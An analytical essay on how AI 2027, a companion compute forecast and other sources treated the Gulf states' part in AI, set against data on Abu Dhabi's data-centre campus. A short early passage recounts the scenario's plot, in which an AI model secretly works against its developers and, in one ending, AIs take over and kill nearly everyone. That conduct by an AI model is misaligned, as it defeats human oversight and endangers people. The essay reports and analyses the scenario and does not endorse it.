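An earlier edition, *Global Trends 2025*, seems to have been more hopeful about the Gulf. *New order to bridge a gulf*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, reported that, according to that edition, the eastward shift of power would give Gulf countries such as the UAE a chance to play a pivotal role in world politics. The newspaper had an obvious interest in that part of the report. Because the passage is a journalist's paraphrase and is about politics in general, it is weak evidence that anyone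 at the council foresaw the Gulf's role in AI. It does suggest that American analysts could imagine the Gulf as an important actor long before the chip deals.

### The Middle East in *AI 2027*

Most of *AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up AI research. In mid-2026 China begins to merge its AI companies into a single effort around DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it.

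The story then divides into two endings. In the first, the committee continues, the AIs gradually take control of both countries, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the second, the committee slows down and OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The United States keeps control of its AI and makes a deal with China.

No Gulf state appears in the story, the 107 numbered notes or the 23 appendices. The phrase "Middle East" appears twice, first in a note to February 2027, when officials have just learned what Agent-2 can do and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. According to the note, first place always goes to the crisis of the moment, such as an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East or political trouble at home.

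The war in that note only distracts the president from AI, whereas the real war of 2026 hit the AI industry directly. Kokotajlo and colleagues did consider data centres as military targets. In their scenario, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. But the danger they described came from the rivalry between the United States and China, while the real attacks came from Iran.

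The second mention, the sentence about irrelevance, comes in February 2028 of the slower ending. By then, OpenBrain's latest model outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task, and the United States and China are opening special economic zones where AI systems will direct factories and build robots. A short paragraph then surveys other countries. Russia resents falling behind and hints at "strategic countermeasures". Some European leaders want an independent AI effort but lack the ability to mount one. A single sentence covers the Middle East, Africa and South America, which together contain about 80 countries.

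That sentence describes the three regions as "recognizing" their growing irrelevance. People can only recognise something that is true, so the narrator is judging the regions' importance as well as describing their mood. The sentence also treats Abu Dhabi, which has sovereign funds and a planned campus, the same as countries that have neither.

The sentence about irrelevance is a poor choice as the main evidence of what Kokotajlo and colleagues believed about the Gulf, though it is their only direct statement on the subject. They state that "our goal is predictive accuracy" and call the scenario a forecast in the title of an appendix, so they can't dismiss a wrong detail as fiction. But they also write that their account up to 2026 is much better grounded than what follows. The sentence comes from that later, less certain period, and from the ending they added as a hopeful alternative to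 the one they found most plausible.

### How other countries fare

The Gulf's treatment looks less unusual when compared with that of other countries. The table uses the same grades for places outside the United States and China that have a specific role in the story.

| Place | What happens to it in *AI 2027* | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | It makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and China considers a blockade or invasion | Holds a resource |
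| Britain | OpenBrain leaves it uninformed about new models, and it later gets limited access as a close ally | Background |
| European Union | Its leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and some later want their own AI effort | Background |
| Russia | It tries to steal Agent-2, fails, joins the summits and later makes threats | Background |
| India and Israel | They join the summits | Background |
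| Middle East as a region | It might have a war, and it becomes less relevant | Background |

In AI 2027, Britain has a formal claim to information because OpenBrain agreed to share its models with the British government's AI Security Institute before deployment. But the company defines deployment as release to outside customers, so it can use a powerful model internally for months without telling Britain. In August 2027, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China, the White House finally gives useful information and limited access to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

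Other governments act but change little. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work), and India, Israel, Russia and China join their summits. The same summits take place in both endings, but the committee votes to carry on in the first and to slow down in the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. Its spies also collect research secrets, which are of little use without a serious AI project at home.

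Almost every country outside the two powers has a minor part in the scenarios, including nuclear states and America's closest allies, so on this evidence the authors did not overlook the Gulf in particular. Anyone arguing that they did would have to explain why the Gulf deserved more attention than Britain or India.

Taiwan is the exception among third countries. It matters in the scenarios because it supplies advanced chips that the United States cannot quickly replace, and because China could take the island by force. Gulf money and sites would matter in the same way only if American companies could not find enough of either at home.

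### Investors and sites in the story

The current web version of the scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and $40 billion in computing costs for 2026, so it loses money even before salaries and other expenses and needs a lot of outside funding. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not identify the investors who cover the loss, though the story later refers to "Wall Street" and to "early investors". They invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and naming its backers would have made it easier to recognise.

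The story could have included a real sovereign fund without changing its plot. MGX supplied only a small part of OpenAI's 2026 round, and OpenBrain could probably have replaced a similar investor. The omission makes the story less complete but, on the known figures, not wrong.

In the scenario's racing ending, early investors are trillionaires by 2029. In the slower ending, people with the right AI investments also grow far richer than everyone else, but even the richest remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". A Gulf fund with shares in OpenBrain could therefore be extremely rich and still irrelevant in the scenario's sense. MGX's stake in Anthropic has similarly brought a large paper gain but no formal control.

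One objection is that AI 2027 separates wealth from control too sharply. Until AIs can replace human workers, a company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year has to keep its investors willing to fund it, which gives them soft power. Amodei worried about this when he decided to seek Gulf money in 2025. The objection is strongest for the scenario's first two years. By 2028, OpenBrain is valued at $10 trillion and can buy factories with a fraction of a percent of its shares, so it no longer depends on any one investor.

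Kokotajlo and colleagues mention an oil state once, as a comparison. In their scenario, governments in 2029 are about to get almost all their revenue from AI companies, "like an impoverished country sitting atop giant oil fields". The comparison is about how a government behaves when it no longer depends on its citizens' work, not about real oil states or how they might use their wealth.

AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's data centre campuses as "sprawled across the country" but linked by billions of dollars' worth of fibre cables. Signals between them take only a few milliseconds, so the campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other. A signal from New York would need at least 55 milliseconds to reach Abu Dhabi, about 11,000 km away, and the cables would pass through other countries' territory or waters. A Gulf campus would therefore fit badly into a single training network, although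 it could still serve customers with finished models.

China also keeps its main site at home, beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant on its east coast. Both governments in the scenario want their most valuable AI closely guarded, which is a good reason to avoid foreign sites. But the scenario does not show anyone weighing the security of a domestic site against the cost and delay of finding enough power for it. In reality, American companies made that trade-off when they agreed to use the Abu Dhabi campus.

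Foreign sites appear at the very end of the racing version. By late 2029 the special economic zones are full of robots and factories, so the AIs open new zones around the world. Governments agree readily because the first investors have become so rich. This is the closest *AI 2027* comes to the Gulf's actual bargain, in which a state offers land and power in return for a share of the gains. But in *AI 2027* the host governments have no terms to negotiate, and by then the AIs are so powerful that terms would hardly help.

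### Where a Gulf host could change the plot

Three episodes in *AI 2027* would become more complicated if some of the leading American companies' computers stood in Abu Dhabi.

The first is the theft of Agent-2, in which an insider with administrator access helps Chinese agents copy the model in under two hours by taking a 4% fragment from each of 25 servers. OpenBrain had kept Agent-2 for its own research, so it would have had little reason to run copies abroad. Hosting Agent-3-mini abroad would be more dangerous. OpenBrain releases this cheaper model to the public in July 2027, and outside testers find that someone with the weights could retrain it to help amateurs design biological weapons. If OpenBrain served African and Asian customers from the Gulf, the weights would be on machines there, and protecting them would depend partly on the host government.

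In the slower ending, the president then uses the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives the government powers over industry for national security. He shuts down the most advanced projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that this works only because the companies' leaders cooperate. If some of the machines were in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could also object or ask for something in return. Washington could respond by withholding new chips. OpenBrain also might not need those machines, since in the story it already leaves out a good part of America's computing power because it is too scattered or too hard to secure.

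The treaty of July 2028 would give a Gulf government its best opportunity. The United States and China agree to replace their chips with ones that can run only AI systems bound by the treaty. According to an appendix on verification, each country could register its most advanced chips with the other and let inspectors check them. Each side would assume the other had hidden a few data centres, but small ones could not compete with the large inspected sites.

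A 5 GW campus in a third country would be large and visible. The United States could register American companies' chips there, but inspectors would still need Emirati permission to enter. The Emirati government's own chips would be harder to cover. Since July 2026 it has been able to import them without a licence, so the United States could not rely on conditions in earlier licences to demand their replacement. The UAE would have to join the treaty or make a separate agreement, and it could ask for something in return. Its choice would rate as a decision that changes the story, the highest of the four grades.

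One defense of *AI 2027* is that two superhuman AIs negotiate this treaty and would easily find a way to bring in a small state. The real building schedule also supports the scenario. Even the campus's first gigawatt is not due until October 2028, three months after the fictional treaty, while China's main site alone draws 4 GW by August 2027 in the story. At those dates and sizes, the UAE would be a minor complication for the negotiators. It would gain real bargaining power only if AI developed more slowly than in *AI 2027* or the campus grew much faster than it has so far.

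## How one compute forecast counted the Gulf

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projects how much AI computing power the world will have at the end of each year to 2027, and who will own and use it. (Europe 2031 has a later forecast with the same title.) Dean's projections are easier to test than the scenario's line about "growing irrelevance". He calls them "uncertain but informed" and relatively independent of the scenario's plot, so readers can check them without first deciding whether AI will take over AI research in 2027.

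No Gulf state has its own row in the forecast. The region falls under "rest of the world", whose share of the world's compute Dean expected to fall from 9% at the end of 2024 to 5% at the end of 2027.

### How the forecast reaches 100 million

Dean forecasts growth from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. He gets this rate by multiplying two trends. Each year, chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

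The production trend depends on the slowest steps in manufacturing. Dean thought TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could process much more silicon, because AI chips had used at most 3% of its relevant production lines in 2023. The tighter limits were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its fast memory, and the supply of that memory. He expected manufacturers to double their capacity for both every year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make.

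Land, electricity and money do not limit the world total in this calculation, so a campus in Abu Dhabi can't raise that total. Every chip that goes there is one another buyer doesn't get. Orders from a rich new customer might lead manufacturers to expand faster, but the manufacturers would have less than three years to do it.

### Who gets the chips

To divide the total, Dean began with estimates of what the largest American companies already owned and what they had spent on AI servers in 2024. He then used their announced budgets for 2025 and his own judgement about which of them would keep expanding. The table gives the shares by owner. Amazon's 2024 share is the remainder after subtracting the others.

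| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | About 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| Data centres built by a leading AI company for itself | None | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 18% | 9% |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

Dean briefly explains the last row by saying that foreign owners would be "somewhat crowded out" for much the same reasons as smaller American ones, which had slightly weaker economic incentives to expand than the largest companies. This commercial argument fits a cloud company in Frankfurt or Osaka that must earn back what it spends better than it fits a Gulf state, which may also be investing for security or for an economy after oil.

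Although its share shrinks, the row would still grow more than sixfold, from about 765,000 H100e to 5 million, while the world total would grow almost twelvefold. But those 5 million have to cover Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, South-East Asia and the Gulf. Chinese companies outside the four in the table have no row of their own, so their chips are presumably included here too.

The forecast also divides compute by user, and in that count the rest of the world's share falls from 18% to 11%. The share is larger than in the owner count because many foreign companies rent from American clouds. Dean assigned half of the rest of the world's 9% in the 2024 owner count to Chinese users, because so much of that compute was in Malaysia and Singapore. He thought Chinese companies were probably renting these chips, or that smugglers had taken some of them to China. Adding this 4.5% to the 9% owned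 by the four Chinese companies gives roughly the 14% that he lists as China's total use.

Later evidence supports the direction of this adjustment, but not its size. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but nobody has shown that Chinese users had half of the row.

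The adjustment reflects the kind of place Dean had in mind for compute outside the two powers, which was reasonable in 2024. A large Emirati campus would be an exception to the rule, because American companies are meant to use most of it and the UAE has promised to keep forbidden users out. Someone who expected such a campus would have needed a separate row for it.

### Converting gigawatts into shares

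The Gulf projects come in gigawatts and the forecast is in H100e, but Dean also estimates how much data-centre power each H100e needs. His figure falls from 700 watts in 2026 to 550 watts in 2027. Dividing a site's power by the right figure gives its compute:

- 5 GW ÷ 550 watts = 9.1 million H100e
- 1 GW ÷ 550 watts = 1.8 million H100e
- 200 MW ÷ 700 watts = 0.29 million H100e

The next table compares these results with the forecast, along with the chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025.

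| Capacity | Status in December 2026 | H100e | Share of Dean's world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | Announced, no completion date | 9.1 million | 9.1% of 100 million (end of 2027) |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | Announced for late 2028 | 1.8 million | 1.8% of 100 million (end of 2027) |
| First two buildings, 200 MW | In commissioning | 0.29 million | 0.7% of 40 million (end of 2026) |
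| Chips for G42 and Humain | Approved in November 2025 | 0.18 million | 0.4% of 40 million (end of 2026) |

At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold almost twice as much compute as Dean left for all countries outside the United States and China. The first gigawatt alone would take more than a third of that amount. The announced capacity, if read as a plan for 2027, therefore contradicts the forecast, but the operating capacity does not. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in late November 2026, lists the site's current compute as zero. Even with both buildings full of chips, the site would have less than 1% of the world total. If the share left for countries outside the United States and China fell evenly from 9% to 5%, those countries would have about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, and the two buildings would hold roughly a ninth of that.

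The announcements contradict the forecast less than the arithmetic suggests, because nobody promised 5 GW by the end of 2027. The reported chip plan is a fairer test because it gave yearly quantities, which would have totaled 3.75 million H100e for the UAE from 2025 to 2027. That total would fill three quarters of the row if all of it belonged there, while G42's one-fifth share would fill only 15%.

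Delays also make the forecast more accurate. Epoch AI's median estimate for the first gigawatt is January 2028, just after Dean's forecast ends. That estimate allows 18 months for each building, and its most optimistic version has construction of eight more starting in December 2025. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of further buildings, and the developers were still mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. Eighteen months from then is mid-2028, so at the end of 2027 the campus may still have little more than its first 200 MW in operation.

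The conversion itself holds up reasonably well. Epoch AI expects 253,000 H100e in the first 200 MW, about 11% below the result from Dean's figures, and just over 2 million in the full gigawatt, about 11% above the corresponding result. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, so a site that also had to run its cooling on the same gigawatt would hold fewer H100e.

The full 5 GW campus would exceed the residual row only if each H100e needed less than 1,000 watts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026, or almost 1,160 watts each. At that rate, 5 GW would power 4.3 million H100e, which would fit in the row but leave little for the rest of the world. Chips installed in 2028 should be more efficient than Abilene's, so Dean's 550 watts is a better guide to the unbuilt campus.

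### Owner, user and location

A count of compute by country can mean three things. An owner count assigns chips to the home country of the company that owns them, a user count to the home country of the company that uses them, and a location count to the country where they are. The results can differ widely, and similar differences appear elsewhere in the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. They link companies headquartered in Vietnam to one position, while four activities take place there. They add that hosting either the headquarters or the activity is not enough to give a government control.

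The table shows how each method would treat five kinds of cluster.

| Cluster | By owner | By user | By location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's chips in Abu Dhabi, rented to OpenAI | United States | United States | UAE |
| G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, rented to OpenAI | UAE | United States | UAE |
| Humain's chips in Riyadh, serving a Saudi ministry | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| A Malaysian company's chips in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese one | Malaysia | China | Malaysia |
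| Microsoft's chips in Virginia, rented to an Emirati bank | United States | UAE | United States |

An American-owned cluster in Abu Dhabi, whatever its size, would therefore add no compute to "rest of the world" in two of the three counts. In Dean's forecast, Oracle's chips there would fall under "rest of the United States" in the owner count and under OpenAI in the user count.

This removes much of the apparent contradiction. Under the reported chip plan, American companies would get four fifths of the UAE's chips. If they also owned four fifths of the compute on a finished 5 GW campus, 7.3 million of its 9.1 million H100e would be counted in the American rows and 1.8 million in the residual row. Dean's owner shares could then be right to within a few percentage points even if every building on the campus opened by 2027.

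Epoch AI, however, thinks G42 probably owns the chips in the first phase and OpenAI uses them. If chips are counted by owner, those 253,000 H100e are Emirati and belong in Dean's residual row, but counting them by user would add about 15% to the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The owner also may not be the one running the machines from day to day. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi deals differ in how much operational control American companies keep.

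Dean breaks AI use down by location in a passing remark about electricity, though not in his main tables. He expected AI to use about 60 GW worldwide at the end of 2027, with 50 GW in the United States and 10 GW in all other countries. If the four Chinese companies kept their 8% of compute in China and it drew an average amount of power, they would need nearly 5 GW. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would use the remaining 5 GW or so, leaving none for any other country. The announced campus therefore can't fit into the forecast when compute is counted by location, regardless of who owns the chips.

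Counting chips by user matters most for predicting which company will train the most powerful model, which was the subject of the scenario Dean was writing for. Counting by owner shows who can sell or redirect the chips. Location determines which country's police can enter the building, which grid supplies it and which countries' missiles can reach it. The Gulf's bargaining position rests largely on location, so a forecast without a location table was bound to understate it.

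### What Epoch AI's data show so far

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million. A correction later the same month lowered the figure by around 1 million. The count covers chips that manufacturers had sold, some of which were not yet running.

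Compute has since grown somewhat faster than he expected. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, compared with his 2.25. If the total grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would end the year near 50 million H100e. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings would then make up about 0.6% of it, slightly less than the 0.7% calculated from the forecast.

The ownership data also support the idea of crowding out, at least up to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the five American hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%. Dean was less accurate about individual companies. He predicted that Google's share would fall, but it rose to a quarter. He also expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025, which would have given it about 1.5 million, but Epoch AI estimates that it owned around 550,000. The shortfall of almost 1 million H100e is more than three times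 the compute planned for the first Abu Dhabi buildings.

Dean's shares are rough. He assumes that xAI uses exactly the chips it owns, yet gives it 9% of the world's compute in 2027 as an owner and 12% as a user. The 3-point difference equals 3 million H100e, or more than 1.6 GW at 550 watts each, and is nearly as large as the entire 4-point decline he expects for the rest of the world. The 5% is therefore too imprecise to rule out a gigawatt in the Gulf.

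Some evidence suggests that the foreign share is not shrinking. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its loose term for projects that foreign governments support. If Nvidia supplies about 60% of the world's AI compute, as Dean assumed for 2023 and 2024, those projects alone would account for roughly 9% of new compute, the same as the residual row's share in 2024. Customers other than the five American giants also led Nvidia's growth in the quarter to January 2026. But according to Epoch AI, Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the countries driving its sovereign business. If foreign owners are keeping their share, the Gulf was not the main reason in 2025.

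It is hard to tell from this data how much compute the Gulf itself owns, because the data also has a residual category, "Other". About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. They include G42, Humain and dozens of smaller cloud companies. Errors also accumulate in this category. According to its changelog, Epoch AI made the April 2026 correction because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from "Other". The error was about 1 million H100e, four times the compute expected in the first two Abu Dhabi buildings, so the whole first phase could have been added to or removed from "Other" without a visible change.

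Counts of AI compute by location are newer and rarer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Dean's forecast, placed about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it cautioned that a machine's location does not show who owns or uses it. Customs records now allow a broader estimate. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% in all other countries.

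Dean's electricity figures imply that the American share by location will be about 83% at the end of 2027. For the share to rise that far from 72%, the United States would have to receive an even larger share of new chips than it has so far. The forecast may therefore underestimate the share outside the two powers, though Malaysia, Europe and Japan could account for the difference without the Gulf.

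Lists of planned sites overstate compute instead. TRG Datacenters' ranking gives the UAE 23.1 million H100e, an implausible total taken from just eight clusters in an Epoch AI dataset that includes unbuilt ones. The total is doubtful even as a count of plans, because the 6.4 GW of power the ranking lists for the UAE would support only about half as many at Dean's 550 watts each. Federal Reserve (2026) charts drawn from Epoch AI's cluster data separate existing systems from expansion planned up to 2030.

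## What could have been known beforehand

Anyone who knows about the Abu Dhabi campus will find hints of it in almost every Gulf announcement of the previous decade. A reader can guard against this by picking a cutoff date, using only what was public by then, and asking whether the same evidence would also have pointed to countries where little happened.

Three dates are useful for judging what could have been known beforehand. The first is the end of 2021, the year Kokotajlo's first story and *Global Trends 2040* came out. The second is the end of 2023, by which time the United States had extended its chip export controls to the Gulf. The third is 2 April 2025, the day before *AI 2027* came out.

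The table lists the main public signs. Most of the dates come from Soliman and CSIS.

| Date | Public sign | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First Emirati minister for AI | Interest |
| 2018 | Founding of G42 | Interest |
| 2019 | An AI university in Abu Dhabi, a Saudi data and AI authority, a Qatari AI strategy | Interest |
| April 2021 | Purchase of a minority stake in G42 by the American firm Silver Lake, for about $800 million | American interest |
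| 2023 | Emirati language models Falcon and Jais | Interest |
| September 2023 | Microsoft and G42's plan for a government cloud | American interest |
| October 2023 | US licence requirement for chips going to the Gulf | Licence dispute |
| December 2023 | G42's promise to phase out Huawei | Licence dispute |
| March 2024 | Launch of MGX, with a target of $100 billion | Money |
| March 2024 | G42's plan for a 1 GW data centre in Kenya | Scale |
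| September 2024 | AI infrastructure fund of MGX, Microsoft and BlackRock, with up to $100 billion to invest | Money |
| Late 2024 | Reported US approval of H100 chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE | Licence dispute |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with limits for each Gulf country | Licence dispute |
| January 2025 | MGX's place among the first four funders of Stargate | Money |
| January 2025 | G42's hope of building about 5 GW in the UAE | Scale |
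| February 2025 | Plans for 1.5 GW at Oxagon and at least 1 GW in France | Scale |
| March 2025 | Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion for the United States | Money |

### The end of 2021

By the end of 2021, Gulf governments had made clear that they wanted to be important in AI. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* (2024) quotes the foreword to a version of the UAE's AI strategy dated July 2021: "The UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one." The strategy projected that AI would add $91 billion to the economy by 2031.

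National AI strategies are weak evidence of what a government will do, because governments publish them whether or not they carry them out. Soliman notes that all six Gulf states now have one, but a Boston Consulting Group ranking of AI readiness puts Saudi Arabia and the UAE in its second-highest class and Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman one class lower.

In 2021 the Gulf also had little to offer that AI companies could not find elsewhere. Aschenbrenner (2024) later estimated in *Situational Awareness* that the cluster behind GPT-4 drew about 10 MW. Developers can find that much power in most rich countries, so they did not yet need to bargain for the Gulf's surplus electricity and land. Washington had not yet restricted AI chip exports either. Anyone who predicted a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi from the evidence available in 2021 would have been right by luck, so neither of that year's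 texts deserves much blame for leaving it out.

### The end of 2023

Two years later the dispute over chips was public. Within two months of the new American controls, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to drop Huawei. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that CSIS quotes. A reader could have predicted from this that the UAE would seek American chips, that its Chinese ties would be the main obstacle, and that the dispute would last.

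G42's promise was better evidence than a national strategy because keeping it cost the company money. Its representatives later told the CSIS researchers that G42 had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. One representative admitted that a good part of the hardware had already lost much of its value, but few companies throw out working equipment to satisfy a foreign regulator unless they badly want what the regulator controls.

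The UAE's own language models were a more misleading clue. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had released Falcon, and G42 had helped develop Jais, an Arabic-English model. Someone who relied mainly on these models would have expected the UAE to become a small competitor of OpenAI. A year later, Emirati professionals told the CSIS researchers that the country's models performed poorly and that they used American ones at work. The UAE became more important as an investor in OpenAI and a host for its computers than as a developer of models.

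Some of the best evidence existed by December 2023 but was not yet public, so a scenario written that month could not have included it. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023 but did not announce it until March 2024. G42 says it sold its shares in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023, but the *Financial Times* did not report its exit from Chinese investments until February 2024.

There was still no public sign of anything on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus. Microsoft's cloud partnership with G42 served Emirati ministries and regulated industries, a common reason to host computing capacity in a country.

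### The people who wrote about it in 2024

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in essays published in June 2024 that the largest training cluster would grow from about 100 MW in 2024 to 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. At that rate, companies would have more trouble finding electricity than chips or money. According to Aschenbrenner, "Where do I find 10GW?" was a favourite topic in San Francisco, and Middle Eastern autocracies were offering "boundless power and giant clusters" in return for a part in developing AGI.

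He wanted American companies to refuse. He argued that physical access to the machines would make it easier to steal a model's weights, which might then end up in China. A host government could also seize the data centre once the race for AGI became intense, or use the possibility of seizure to gain influence. Making chips abroad seemed tolerable to him, like having uranium deposits abroad, but he compared putting the data centre for AGI abroad to building and storing the nuclear weapons there.

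He proposed using American natural gas instead. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs drilling three wells a month each could finish in ten months. The power stations would cost about $100 billion. He blamed the shortage of power on climate commitments and slow permits, since gas was plentiful.

Eleven months before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, Aschenbrenner was right about the offers and how tempting they were. He also repeated a rumour that someone was building a 1 GW cluster with 1.4 million H100 equivalents in Kuwait, which was wrong, or far too early. Kuwait can't have had more than about 200 MW of data centres at the end of 2024, including those under construction, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia had most of the region's 1 GW.

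Aschenbrenner also presented the Gulf and the United States as alternatives, but companies chose both. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that checks the essays against later events, lists both Stargate UAE and the ten gas plants Meta ordered for a planned 7.5 GW site in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner's fears of theft and seizure remain untested because they concern more powerful AI than the Gulf has hosted so far. He did not list an attack by a neighbouring country among the dangers, but such an attack damaged Amazon's sites in 2026.

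Other writers treated the Gulf's ambitions as a matter of foreign policy. *AI Diplomacy Emerges as a Key Factor in Gulf Foreign Policy*, an August 2024 report by the consultancy DGA Group, already described the basic bargain of 2025, in which the UAE turned away from China in exchange for American technology. The report called this turn significant but precarious.

Later that year, Winter-Levy wrote in *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that some policymakers hoped a promise of American computing power would draw the Gulf states away from China and strengthen a coalition against Iran. American officials later pursued both aims. They set conditions for G42 concerning China and cited Iran in their reasons for the July 2026 upgrade.

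In December Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sorted the American debate into three strategies, after dozens of interviews in the United States, the Gulf and India:

- Control would keep the most advanced chips and models among a few close allies.
- Diffusion would sell them widely and quickly, so that customers settle on American technology before China can supply them.
- Leverage would sell them country by country in return for concessions.

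The choice between control and diffusion depended partly on beliefs about AI. People who expected sudden breakthroughs within a few years tended to favour control, because even a short lead could then be decisive. Those who expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, tended to prefer diffusion.

Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving towards leverage and that all three strategies would have supporters under Trump. His more specific expectations were partly right. He inferred from Trump's choices for interior secretary and head of the Environmental Protection Agency that the new administration would put building at home ahead of building abroad, but five months later Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi. Winter-Levy also suspected that Trump might not bargain very hard with Gulf rulers because he was close to many of them, and critics of the deals have since made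 much the same complaint. The concession Winter-Levy had in mind was a peace agreement between Saudi Arabia and Israel, whereas the public terms of the 2025 deals were about investment and the security of the chips.

### The day before *AI 2027*

On 24 January 2025, ten weeks before *AI 2027*, CSIS published a figure for the size of the Gulf's plans, which these writers had not given. Its four authors, one of them Winter-Levy, had travelled to the UAE the previous autumn with other American researchers. Senior G42 executives told the group they thought the company could develop around 5 GW of data centres in the country, mostly to run models rather than train them, but gave no date. Four months after CSIS published the figure, the two presidents unveiled a 5 GW campus.

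A careful reader would still have discounted the number. It came from executives who wanted export licences, and the Emirati government had paid some of the delegation's travel costs, though not for the research or writing. In public, Khazna's chief executive was forecasting only 850 MW in the UAE by 2029. The firm business was smaller still, at 160 MW across two 30 MW sites and one 100 MW site for Microsoft. According to CSIS, G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much, or 1.6 to 16 GW, which is too wide a range to be a plan.

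Electricity forecasts suggested that the UAE could power a 5 GW campus, but with little to spare. CSIS cites projections by the consultancy PwC that the UAE would be able to generate 26.6 GW in 2030 and would need 21.2 GW for itself. A 5 GW campus would use 93% of the remaining 5.4 GW.

The evidence that American companies would come was firmer. Microsoft and other leading cloud and AI companies told the researchers that, if licences kept arriving quickly, nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States, especially for building gigawatt sites fast. A foreign official also said that Sheikh Tahnoun, who was in charge of both G42 and MGX, expected AI to do any human job soon. If so, Tahnoun shared the main premise of *AI 2027*.

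The CSIS paper recommended that Washington support Microsoft's projects and be wary of the UAE's wider plans. It predicted that the diffusion rule, then eleven days old, would favour American cloud companies over Emirati ones. BIS abandoned the rule less than four months later. The paper reported that G42 might look for partners besides Microsoft, but the executives had not suggested any. It mentions OpenAI, which later became the customer for the first gigawatt, mainly as a recipient of Emirati money.

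G42's private timetable was too optimistic. Its executives expected to have hundreds of megawatts running by the end of 2026, which is barely possible if the Ajman site and the first two buildings on the campus all open within weeks. Khazna announced Ajman in October 2024 and said it would take 15 to 18 months to build, so the site is at least eight months late if construction began then. The executives also expected several gigawatts by the end of 2027, including the site in Kenya, and that now looks unachievable.

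### What forecasters were asked

Forecasting sites are a useful check on hindsight because they record what people believed at the time. But no forecasting question about the amount of compute in the Gulf, or about chip licences for Gulf companies, has been found, so there is no known probability from early 2025 for judging how surprising the May deals were.

The closest match is *Will controlled AI chips be smuggled into China*, which opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in January 2024. It asked, for each of twelve countries, whether smugglers would move chips through it to China before 2026. At one point while the questions were open, the forecasts were 65% for the UAE, 56% for Malaysia and 50% for Saudi Arabia. Customs records later suggested large-scale smuggling in Malaysia. Regardless of how Metaculus resolved the questions in 2026, they covered the Gulf only as a possible transit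 point for chips bound for China, not as a host for American companies.

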